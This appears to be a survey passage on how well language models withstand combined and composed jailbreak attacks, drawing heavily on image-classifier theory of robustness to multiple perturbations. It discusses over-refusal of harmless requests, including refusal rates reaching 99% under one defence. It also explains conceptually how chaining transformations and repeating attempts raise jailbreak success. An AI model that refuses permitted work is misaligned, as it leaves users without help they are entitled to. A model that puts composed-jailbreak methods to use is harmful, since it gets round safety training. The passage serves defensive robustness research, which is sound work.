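# Robustness of language models to combined and composed jailbreak attacks

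## Attack types, their union and their composition

A jailbreak is a reworded or disguised request that gets a language model to answer something it would refuse if asked plainly. Developers train their models to resist the jailbreaks they know about, but attackers can choose from many, trying them one after another or applying several to the same request. Researchers found a similar problem in image classifiers some years earlier. Classifiers trained to withstand one kind of tampering often remained vulnerable to others, and training against several kinds at once reduced their accuracy. Language models may face the same difficulty in achieving robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attack. The two lines of research share only part of the vocabulary needed to study this question.

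### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would still read it correctly. The attacker may add faint noise to a photograph or rotate it by a few degrees. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

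Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write the altered image as x + r, where x is the original and r is a perturbation from a set S of permitted changes. An attack type is a set of this kind whose changes share one rule, such as pixel noise below a fixed size or rotations up to a fixed angle.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs together with the correct label or response. It has an inner and an outer step. The inner step searches the permitted changes for the one that raises the model's loss (its numerical error) the most, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to bring that loss down. In the form that *MixAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training for language models, gives:

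choose θ to minimise E[ max over x′ in N(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

N(x) is the set of altered versions of x, y the correct label, L the loss, and E an average over the training data. The inner search covers only the alterations the developer included in N(x), so the procedure gives no guarantee against others. Language models need a different loss, because a harmful request has no single correct label. The usual loss has one term that makes harmful answers less likely, one that makes safe answers more likely, and one that preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

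*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in a way that later work has mostly kept. An attacker wants an on-topic response to a prompt P that the model should refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The rule that turns P into P′ counts as a transformation if the harmful intent stays recoverable. Encoding, translation and role-play framing are all attack types in this sense.

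Wei and colleagues also point out that jailbreaks differ from classical adversarial examples. A jailbreak elicits something the model can do, whereas an image attack causes a mistake. Jailbreaks are also usually readable by people, and the same one often works on many requests. An attack on an image classifier succeeds with any wrong label, but a jailbreak must produce a usable answer. It can therefore fail either because the model refuses or because the model doesn't understand the prompt, a distinction that matters a good deal for combined attacks. Wei and colleagues label the second kind of failure "unclear".

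### Success rates and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer that serves the request. The name is slightly misleading because the rate counts the attacker's goals that are achieved, not individual attempts (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). Studies also define success differently. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi et al., 2026) requires an answer that is unsafe and fulfils the original request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) counts every response that violates a published safety standard, so some of the successes it counts would have occurred without any attack.

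Maple and colleagues gave each model every request twice, once plain and once transformed. Across eight models with downloadable weights, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for transformed ones, though it fell for three of the models. The benchmark cannot show whether those three recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the transformed text, or produced disguised answers that the automated judge could not read.

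A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, or in the words of Maple and colleagues, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". The second thing to measure is therefore over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) has the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, a routine programming matter that shares its vocabulary with something worse. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define two rates side by side:

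over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. *SSP-Bench* (2026) instead reports a trade-off, with a rank correlation of 0.836 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The choice of models may explain part of the conflict, since including several weak models that do badly on both measures will hide a trade-off among the better ones.

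Added defences can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts, which attack success rates alone don't show. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two defences that have similar attack success rates, using 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. The undefended model refused 53% of them. One defended model refused 66%, and the other, which used latent adversarial training (perturbing a model's internal activations instead of its text), refused 99%.

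### Four attackers

The simplest attacker has one type and uses it on everything. For an image classifier f, Tramèr and Boneh measure the damage by the adversarial error rate:

R(f; S) = E[ max over r in S of 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the classifier gives a wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, is 1 − R.

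Suppose there are n types, S₁ to Sₙ. One way to summarise them is the average risk:

R_avg = (1/n) × [ R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ) ]

An average over attack types corresponds to an attacker who picks a type at random without looking at the input. The 18.65% reported by Maple and colleagues is such an average. It combines role-play and template attacks, which drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, with encoding attacks, which did so less than 15% of the time. Averages are useful for checking whether protection against one type came at the expense of another, but they overstate security because real attackers do not choose at random.

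The union attacker picks, for each input, whichever single type works best. The corresponding quantity is the worst-case risk:

R_max = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

R_max is never smaller than R_avg or the risk from the strongest single type, because the attacker chooses a type for each input and can use a weak type where the strong one fails. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) applies the same idea to training. Its method searches for a perturbation of each type separately, then trains on the one with the largest loss. For jailbreaks, the counterpart of R_max is the union success rate, the share of requests on which at least one attack in a set succeeds.

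The fourth attacker uses composition, which means applying two or more transformations in sequence to the same input. If the attacker applies M₁ and then M₂ to a request p, the model receives M₂(M₁(p)). The reverse order, M₁(M₂(p)), counts as a different attack.

Vision research also has an intermediate case, the affine attack of Tramèr and Boneh. It mixes two perturbation types under a shared budget, with a fraction β of the permitted size going to the first and 1 − β to the second. Setting β to 1 or 0 leaves only one type, so an affine attacker is always at least as strong as the union attacker. A composition of jailbreaks has no shared budget to divide, and it is not guaranteed to be at least as strong as the union.

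### A worked example

If three transformations succeed on 10, 10 and 12 of 100 harmful requests, the best single attack has a success rate of 12% and the average is 10.7%. Neither number measures how much these successes overlap, which determines the size of their union.

If the successes are nested, so that the third transformation works wherever the first two do, the union is 12 and the other two transformations gain the attacker nothing. If the successes are disjoint, so that no more than one transformation works on any request, the union is 10 + 10 + 12 = 32. Independence, where success with one transformation carries no information about the others, falls between these limits. All three transformations then fail on a given request with probability 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.713, and the union is about 29.

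The overlap matters to the defender too. If the developer blocks the third transformation completely and changes nothing else, the other attacks still succeed on ten requests in the nested case and twenty in the disjoint one. The count falls further only if there is transfer, meaning that a defence against one attack type also protects against another.

Real overlaps tend to fall in the middle. *MixAT* tests Zephyr-7B, a small open model, after one version of latent adversarial training. No single attack succeeded on more than 30% of requests, but for 52.5% of requests at least one attack succeeded. If the attacks had been independent, with the same individual rates, that combined figure would have been more than 75%, so they shared many of their successes. The highest single rate was still more than twenty percentage points below the combined rate.

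A union over transformations is also a union over attempts, so its success rate depends partly on how many attempts it includes. Language models often answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. If a request succeeds with probability p in one attempt, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. For example, the *Second Key Update* of the International AI Safety Report (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts.

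Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from the best of 392 answers per request, while the second came from a single answer. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed 98% of the time. They also sent untransformed requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B fifty times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one apparently harmful answer for 83% of them. That figure is partly due to the request set, since the same paper shows that many of its 160 "harmful" requests were barely harmful. But the control is the right one, because fifty transformations should outperform fifty plain attempts before anyone credits the transformations.

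Errors by the automated judge accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and its errors are independent, three failed attempts at a request will produce at least one false success about 14% of the time. Maple and colleagues used a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labeled set.

### Why composition has no such bounds

The success rate for the union of the three transformations had to be between 12 and 32. The first two each had a rate of 10, but those rates don't limit how often their composition succeeds. It might succeed on 60 requests or on none.

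Image attacks usually have an adjustable strength. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) applies changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation one after another and searches for the most damaging strength of each. If the range for each change includes "no change", a thorough search finds a sequence at least as effective as the best single change, because it can leave the others out. Order also matters, since a learned order raised the attack success rate over a random one by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, two standard image collections.

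Most text transformations have no adjustable strength. When two are composed, the second acts on the output of the first and may erase the first's effect. The second may also have little effect itself, as when it rearranges words that the first has already encoded. Bugnot and colleagues therefore check each composed prompt for traces of both transformations, a condition they call completeness. The target model may also fail to decode a request with two layers of disguise. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for such attacks. A model below the threshold misses the meaning and responds harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. Above it, the attack works unless safety training has covered the disguised form.

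When a composition succeeds more often than its best component the effect is synergy, and when it succeeds less often it is interference. The test of Bugnot and colleagues for synergy, which most of the pairs they measured failed, is

ASR(M₂(M₁(p))) > max( ASR(M₁), ASR(M₂) )

where ASR stands for the attack success rate over all requests p. The comparison is with the better component and not with the union. Two transformations that each succeed on 10 different requests have a union of 20. A composition of them that succeeds on 15 shows synergy and still reaches fewer requests than the two would separately, although it needs one attempt per request where they need two.

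An attacker can include compositions as well as single transformations in the union, but the list grows quickly. From n transformations one can form n × (n − 1) ordered pairs without repetition and n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) ordered triples. Bugnot and colleagues tried all 132 ordered pairs of twelve transformations on 520 requests, which made 68,640 composed prompts for each target model. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, starts from a library of 20 transformations, which gives 380 pairs and 6,840 triples. Some of those orders make no sense, but Huang reports thousands of valid compositions of two or three steps. The same library would give 116,280 four-step sequences. No developer can train on every sequence separately, so a defence has to generalise from the ones used in training.

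### From images to requests

There are two reasons to expect jailbreaks to follow a pattern similar to the vision result. Adversarial training covers the set of attacks that the developer searched, for text as for images. Combining separate defences also may not preserve the robustness of each. Tramèr and Boneh note that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may be robust to neither.

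Defences against two jailbreak types need not conflict in the way that defences against two image attacks can. An image classifier must distinguish its classes under every attack, and the trade-off theorems of 2017 to 2019 concern cases where two attack types force it to rely on different features of the image. A language model, by contrast, should respond to a harmful request in the same way under every disguise, by withholding the harmful answer. The conflict could reappear with harmless requests in the same forms, such as an encoded recipe or a villain's speech for a play, because a model that learns to refuse requests because of their form will refuse these too.

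## 2017 to 2019: why resisting one image perturbation can mean exposure to another

By 2017 adversarial training could give image classifiers real protection against small pixel noise, and researchers had begun testing the protected classifiers on other kinds of change. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about a tenth of its width, which is three pixels on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each image, they searched a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift for one that the classifier got wrong. Under this attack, accuracy on MNIST was 26.0% for an ordinary classifier and 1.2% for one trained against pixel noise.

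The difference came from the shifts. Against shifts alone, the ordinary classifier scored 89.8% and the noise-trained one 34.1%, while against rotations alone they scored 71.0% and 72.0%. The weakness was also easy to miss, because a gradient-based attack, the usual way to search for harmful pixel noise, left the noise-trained classifier at 81.2%, slightly above the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, however, noise training raised accuracy under the full grid from 2.8% to 6.0%. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are "largely orthogonal".

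These measurements do not show whether the digit classifier's exposure was an accident of training or an unavoidable result of resisting noise. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a case and proved that any classifier that resists noise in it must have this kind of exposure.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The construction is a two-class task that Tsipras and colleagues had used earlier to show that ordinary accuracy can conflict with resistance to noise. Each input has d + 1 numerical features, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

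x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), independently, with η = α/√d

N(yη, 1) is a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, and α is a positive constant. The feature x₀ is strong because it usually equals the label, while each of the other features is weak. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. If p₀ is also 97.7%, the strong feature and the sum predict the label equally well.

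Tramèr and Boneh first consider two kinds of noise. With l-infinity noise of size ε, an attacker can change every feature by up to ε. In a photograph, this is a faint disturbance across the whole picture. With l1 noise of size ε, the changes can total at most ε, but they can all be concentrated on one or two features.

To make the weak features look like those of the other class, the attacker must move all 10,000 of them by 0.04. That is l-infinity noise of size 0.04, but l1 noise of size 400. Reversing the strong feature means moving it from 1 to −1, which takes a size of 2 by either measure. Faint noise everywhere therefore destroys the weak features and leaves the strong one intact, while a single large change does the opposite. The accuracies of three classifiers follow from the model:

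| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity noise of 0.04 | l1 noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Most accurate combination of the two | 99.5% | 14% | 85% |

The l-infinity attacker moves the weak sum by 400, from an average of 200 to an average of −200, while the l1 attacker can move it by only 2. The combination in the last row weights the two kinds of evidence to minimize errors on unmodified inputs. It is the best of the three classifiers when there is no attack, but its average over the two attacks is just under 50%, like those of the other two.

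### Why no classifier resists both kinds of noise

Theorem 1 extends this to all classifiers. If the l-infinity attacker has a budget of 2η and the l1 attacker a budget of 2, then R_avg, the average of the error rates under the two attacks, is at least 1/2 for every classifier. A classifier that always answers +1 also has an R_avg of 1/2. Tramèr and Boneh call two such attack types mutually exclusive perturbations, meaning that no classifier has an average error rate across both that is better than chance.

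The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first is from class +1, and its strong and weak features all point to +1 until the l-infinity attacker reverses the weak ones. The second is from class −1, and its features all point to −1 until the l1 attacker reverses the strong one. Both inputs then have a strong feature pointing to +1 and weak features pointing to −1. They come from the same distribution but have opposite correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

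Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 to inputs of this mixed kind, and b the probability that it answers +1 to the reverse mixture (strong feature pointing to −1, weak features to +1). Its accuracies under the two attacks are

accuracy under l-infinity noise = ½ (1 + a − b)

accuracy under l1 noise = ½ (1 + b − a)

and they always add up to 1. Both attackers here follow a fixed recipe that depends on the label and not on the classifier. An attacker who searches for the best perturbation within each budget can only do more damage, so the average accuracy is at most 1/2. Since R_max is never smaller than R_avg, the bound also covers the union attacker. Nothing in the argument refers to the size of the model, the training method or the amount of data.

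One possible defence is to detect which attack has occurred and pass the input to a classifier specialised for it. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) pursue this idea in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, and prove for their own toy task that different perturbation types produce different distributions of attacked inputs. In the setting of Theorem 1, however, the distributions are the same because each attack produces the two mixtures in equal shares, so a detector could do no better than chance.

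The result also extends to other pairs of norms, the standard measures of a perturbation's size. In the example with 10,000 features, reversing the weak ones takes a perturbation of size 0.04 in the l-infinity norm, 4 in the l2 norm (straight-line distance) and 400 in the l1 norm. Reversing the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in all three. The trade-off is sharp when reversing the weak features takes a small perturbation in one norm and a large one in the other. Tramèr and Boneh state it for dual pairs l_p and l_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is less than 2. Demontis and colleagues had earlier shown this kind of trade-off for linear classifiers.

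### Noise against rotation

Theorem 2 concerns the combination that Engstrom and colleagues had tested. A rotation or shift mostly moves pixel values around rather than changing them. Tramèr and Boneh model this as a rearrangement of the features that can move x₀ to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them among themselves achieves nothing, and the attacker can gain only by moving the strong feature, x₀. The model also lets x₀ vary around y with a standard deviation of 1/α, because otherwise a classifier could find it after the move by looking for a value of exactly 1 or −1.

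A classifier can withstand the rearrangement by leaving out the N positions that x₀ can reach and adding up the remaining weak features. It is then open to l-infinity noise. A classifier that relies on x₀ resists the noise but fails when the attacker moves x₀ elsewhere. According to Theorem 2 every classifier faces some version of this choice:

R_avg ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

The last term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so the two attack types are nearly mutually exclusive when N is large.

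The proof follows the same plan as that of Theorem 1, but here the attacker must reverse the strong feature without changing any values. Suppose the label is +1 and x₀ is close to 1. The weak features have a standard deviation of 1, so several of the 48 within reach are usually close to −1. The attacker moves one of these into the strong feature's position and moves the strong feature in among the weak ones, where a value near 1 is not unusual. The input now looks much like one with its strong feature reversed.

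Tramèr and Boneh make this exact with a halfway distribution in which all d + 1 features are weak. Swapping x₀ with a randomly chosen one of the N positions brings both the original inputs and inputs with a reversed strong feature close to this distribution in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The attacker can therefore apply the swap to the original inputs and then run the swap for the reversed inputs backwards, which leads from the original inputs almost to the reversed ones. The error term arises because, after a swap, the evidence that a strong feature is hidden somewhere is an average over N possible hiding places, and its fluctuations shrink like 1/√N.

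With only 50 possible positions, the size of that term matters. Tramèr and Boneh estimated it numerically for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has an error rate below 10% against the noise and another does against the shifts, but any single classifier has an average error rate of at least about 42.5% across the two. A later paper, *Can we have it all?*, also proves a quantitative trade-off between spatial robustness and robustness to pixel noise in a simple statistical setting.

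### Mixing two perturbations in one input

The theorems so far concern an attacker who uses one perturbation type per input. An affine attacker splits the budget between two types, β to one and 1 − β to the other. Whether the attacker gains from this depends on the types.

Claim 3 covers two kinds of l_p noise and a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum w·x + b and answers with its sign. Mixing then adds nothing to the union. The damage from a perturbation r is the change w·r in the score, and for a mixture this is

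w·(βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂) = β(w·r₁) + (1 − β)(w·r₂)

A weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so the attacker does at least as well by using only the more damaging type of noise at full strength. In the example, full l-infinity noise moves the weak sum by 400 and full l1 noise moves it by 2, while an even split moves it by 201. The claim holds for any data distribution and for classifiers that are linear near each input.

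The same geometry can also help the defender. A linear classifier divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) shows that if the l1 and l-infinity sets around an input lie on the same side of that boundary, so does every point on a straight line between them. This enlarged region can contain l2 perturbations a few times larger than those in the two original sets, so protection against l1 and l-infinity perturbations extends to l2 perturbations as well.

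Claim 3 can fail for non-linear classifiers, so resisting whichever single type of perturbation the attacker picks does not guarantee resistance to a blend of them. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with slightly different budgets, which for 10,000 weak features come to l-infinity noise of 0.03 and l1 noise of 3. Their classifier takes only the sign of the strong feature and adds it, suitably weighted, to the sum of the weak features. It keeps at least 65% accuracy against the union of the two types, because the l1 attacker can reverse the sign once but gains nothing useful from the rest of the budget. An affine attacker instead uses two thirds of the l-infinity budget and one third of the l1 budget, which is just enough to move the mean of the weak features to zero and set the strong feature to zero. The input then carries no information about its label, so any classifier can only guess.

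The example also shows that the mutual exclusion in Theorem 1 depends on the strengths of the two attack types. With l-infinity noise of 0.04, no classifier beats chance on the average of the two types, but at 0.03 one does, even though the l1 attacker has a larger budget than before.

Theorem 4 shows that even linear classifiers do worse against a mixture of l-infinity noise and rotation than against the union. It assumes that the classifier gives every weak feature a positive weight and the strong feature a larger one, and that N is greater than 2. The proof constructs an input that the classifier gets right under either attack alone but wrong under the mixture. Suppose the input's score is 1.1, in units where full-strength noise lowers the score by 1 and the best available swap also lowers it by 1. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1, so the answer stays correct. But if the best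 swap exchanges the strong feature with its nearest neighbour, it uses only 2 of the 49 positions in the budget. The attacker can still apply 47/49 of the noise, which lowers the score by a further 0.96 to −0.86, and the classifier gets the answer wrong.

The two results differ because half the noise does half the damage, whereas a small part of the rotation budget may already do all the damage rotation can do. Theorem 4 proves that the mixture is strictly stronger, but not by how much. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that adding noise to rotations and shifts lowered accuracy roughly additively. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained also lost much more accuracy to mixtures with rotation than to mixtures of two noises.

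Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition*, object to making the two attacks share a budget. A person can barely tell a slightly rotated image from the same image with faint noise added, so there is little reason to make the attacker give up some noise in order to rotate the image. They study a full-strength rotation or shift followed by the full amount of noise. In the original version of the data model, with x₀ equal to 1 or −1, they prove that no linear classifier of the form sign(w·x) can exceed 50% accuracy against this composed attack, although a linear classifier can exceed 99% without an attack.

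Their theorem requires the attacker to reach d/8 positions. For an image the size of an MNIST digit, that is 98, twice as many as shifts of up to three pixels allow. The theorem also does not cover non-linear classifiers, and Rowe and colleagues expect sufficiently deep networks to do better than chance. Part of the result is unsurprising, because the composition includes noise alone and rotation alone as special cases. Every classifier is therefore already close to chance against the composition wherever Theorem 2 applies.

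### From the model to photographs

All of these proofs depend on the data model, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize only that current classifiers may be vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics of images, which may share some properties with the strong and weak features.

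A more basic reason for caution is that the attacked inputs in Theorem 1 are truly ambiguous. Inputs from opposite classes have the same distribution after the attack, so no observer could label them. A photograph with faint noise, or one turned by a few degrees, is not ambiguous to a person. People must therefore use some image features that survive both changes, and the theorem's data model leaves such features out. If the strong feature took the values 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, l1 noise of size 2 could not change its sign, and a classifier that used it alone would keep 97.7% accuracy against both kinds of noise. The theorem describes the case where every useful feature is fragile under one attack or the other. Measurements are needed to tell whether this is true of the features a trained network has learned.

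Tramèr and Boneh note that rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could check for these pixels and choose between a classifier trained on rotations and one trained on noise. In principle this would achieve the best possible average risk, though perhaps not the best worst-case risk. Their networks trained on both attacks did not learn this solution, which they think may point to a limitation in adversarial training. If so, some of the trade-off seen in practice comes from the training method rather than the data.

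In early measurements, resistance to one image perturbation tended to come with greater exposure to another, but not always. Engstrom and colleagues found that noise training made their digit classifier much worse under combined rotations and shifts but made their CIFAR-10 classifier slightly better. *Transfer of adversarial robustness between perturbation types* tests 32 attacks of five types on part of ImageNet and reports that robustness to one type does not always bring robustness to another and sometimes reduces it.

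### Learning to resist a union

Theorems 1 and 2 are about whether a robust classifier exists. If one does, a developer still has to find it from a limited number of examples, which might be harder when it must resist several attack types. Results from learning theory are fairly encouraging on this question, under some conditions.

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for any perturbation type, as summarised in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A perturbation type here is any rule that assigns each input a set of altered versions. The union and the composition of two types are also such rules, so the theorem covers both. But the learner may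 have to return a classifier outside the class, such as a majority vote of several members. For some classes with a VC dimension of 1, no method that must return a single member works.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, show how the cost grows with the number of perturbations. (The "multi-robust" of the title refers to groups of inputs, not to attack types, but their theorem for a single group applies to unions.) Suppose each input has at most k altered versions, and let OPT be the worst-case error of the best classifier in the class. Their method reaches a worst-case error of at most

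2 · OPT + ε

The number of training examples the method needs grows roughly with the square of the natural logarithm of k, the number of perturbations. A union of attack types adds their numbers of perturbations, while a composition multiplies them. Two types with 775 perturbations each have a union of at most 1,550, which raises the squared logarithm by about a fifth compared with one type. Their composition can have about 600,000, which quadruples it. Neither increase makes the number of examples prohibitive, but the method also has to run the classifier on every altered version in every round of training, and that work grows in proportion to k.

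Ahmadi and colleagues also show that the most obvious method, training on all the altered copies and minimising the total number of mistakes, can fail badly. In a version of their example, there are 200 inputs with 100 altered copies each. One classifier makes 99 mistakes, each on a copy of a different input, while another makes 100 mistakes, all on copies of the same input. Ordinary training selects the first because it makes fewer mistakes. But an attacker needs only one misclassified copy per input, and so can defeat the first classifier on 99 inputs, a worst-case error rate of 49.5%, and the second on only one, a rate of 0.5%.

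Ahmadi and colleagues adapt a 2015 algorithm by Feige, Mansour and Schapire that trains a classifier in each of a series of rounds. After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the copies that the latest classifier got wrong. At the end, all the classifiers vote on the label. The factor of 2 in the bound comes from this vote, which can be wrong on an attacked input only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and do not recommend it for large neural networks, which may not benefit from voting.

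None of this weakens Theorem 1. If the best possible classifier has an error rate of 50%, the guarantee only limits error to twice that, or 100%, which rules nothing out. The guarantee is useful only when some classifier in the class already resists the whole union of perturbations fairly well.

These guarantees also assume that the developer knows which perturbations to expect. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) removes that assumption but gives the learner a perfect attack oracle, which takes any classifier and input and either certifies that the classifier is robust there or returns a perturbation that defeats it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies the case in between, where the developer has a list of possible perturbation types and the attacker uses one of them. If the types are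 nested, like noise of increasing size, and some classifier in the class being considered makes no errors under the true type, the learner can succeed from examples alone. If different types have different best classifiers, no method that learns from examples alone can succeed for all of them.

Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem with a classifier that keeps one predictor for each attack type and abstains when they disagree. Abstaining on a manipulated input is not an error, but abstaining on an unmodified one is, much as over-refusal is for a language model. In the numerical example, the two predictors would be the strong feature and the weak sum. They disagree on 4.4% of unmodified inputs, and each attack can reverse one of them but almost never both. The combined error against the union, counting those abstentions, is below 5%, whereas a classifier that must always answer cannot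 get below 50%.

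## 2019 to 2023: training image classifiers against several perturbations

The 2019 theorems describe a statistical model that leaves out most of what a photograph contains. To test whether the same conflict arises in real networks, Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST against two or three attack types at once. All of these classifiers were less robust than separate classifiers trained against one type each. Later training methods recovered part of the loss, so some of it must have come from the training procedure rather than the attacks themselves.

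### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh used two strategies. Both begin by generating one attacked copy of each training image for every attack type. The "avg" strategy trains on all the copies, which lowers the average risk R_avg. The "max" strategy trains only on the copy with the highest loss, and so aims at the worst-case risk R_max. If A_i is the attack of type i, the losses for an image x with label y are

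avg: (1/n) × [ L(f(A₁(x)), y) + … + L(f(A_n(x)), y) ]

max: the largest of L(f(A₁(x)), y), …, L(f(A_n(x)), y)

To measure the trade-off, Tramèr and Boneh also trained a separate classifier against each type of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained against l-infinity noise kept 71.0% accuracy under that noise, and the one trained against l1 noise kept 66.2% under l1 noise. Without a trade-off, a single classifier could match both, and its accuracy under the union could be as high as 66.2% if l1 noise also defeated every image that l-infinity noise did. The table compares this maximum with the results of "max" training, which did slightly better than "avg" in all four cases. "Rotation" here includes small shifts.

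| Images and attack types | Union accuracy without a trade-off | Union accuracy after "max" training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity noise and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| MNIST, l-infinity noise and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| MNIST, l-infinity, l1 and l2 noise | 71.8% | 52.4% |

The first three gaps are five to eight percentage points, far from the mutual exclusion in the theorems. Training on several perturbation types was also much better than training on l-infinity noise alone, which gave union accuracies of 16.4%, 8.7%, 0.2% and 6.8% in the same four cases. On CIFAR-10, the model trained only on l1 noise had 53.4% accuracy under l-infinity noise, while the model trained only on l-infinity noise had 16.4% under l1 noise.

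The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on both noises had an accuracy of 62.5% against l1 noise, 65.7% against the other noise, and 61.1% against their union, where the attacker chooses the noise for each image. The choice gained the attacker only 1.4 points over always using l1. Nearly every image misclassified under the other noise was also misclassified under l1, and most images withstood either both or neither. Of the 5.1 points lost, 3.7 came from the classifier being worse than the l1 specialist against l1 noise.

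Both multi-attack classifiers on CIFAR-10 reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images but were less accurate on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised the training images because they did not learn features that are robust to both attacks.

### Gradient masking

The fourth gap, almost twenty points, has a different cause. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. A classifier can defeat such an attack without being robust if its gradients are not useful to the attacker. This is called gradient masking, and an attack that doesn't use gradients will expose it.

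Tramèr and Boneh traced the gradient masking on MNIST to the first layer of the network. Training against l-infinity noise of size 0.3 had produced filters that output zero for any pixel value below 0.3. The background pixels of an MNIST digit have value 0, and noise limited to 0.3 per pixel can't lift them over this threshold, so the filters do defend against l-infinity noise. An l1 or l2 attack can change a few pixels by more than 0.3 and exceed the threshold. But the filter's gradient is zero for any pixel below the threshold, so a gradient-based search can't use it to find which pixels to raise.

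The classifier trained only against l-infinity noise appeared to keep 78.1% accuracy under gradient-based l2 noise, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's predictions, reduced this to 14.0%. The classifier trained only against l2 noise, whose robustness was mostly genuine, scored 74.7% on the gradient-based test. A classifier with masked gradients can therefore look better during training than one that is actually robust, and the training procedure cannot distinguish them.

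The classifiers trained on all three noises learned the same thresholds, which helped them resist l-infinity noise but partly masked their gradients for the other two. Researchers had previously thought that training against a strong gradient-based attack prevented masking. The 52.4% is therefore poor evidence that the three noises conflict, because some of the shortfall comes from the search failing to find attacks to train on.

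### Multi steepest descent

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter put part of the blame on the way "max" and "avg" search for perturbations. Each attack type runs its own search to the end, and the comparison between types comes only afterwards. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, compares the types at every step. From the current perturbation δ, it computes one candidate for each norm p:

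candidate_p = P_p(δ + v_p)

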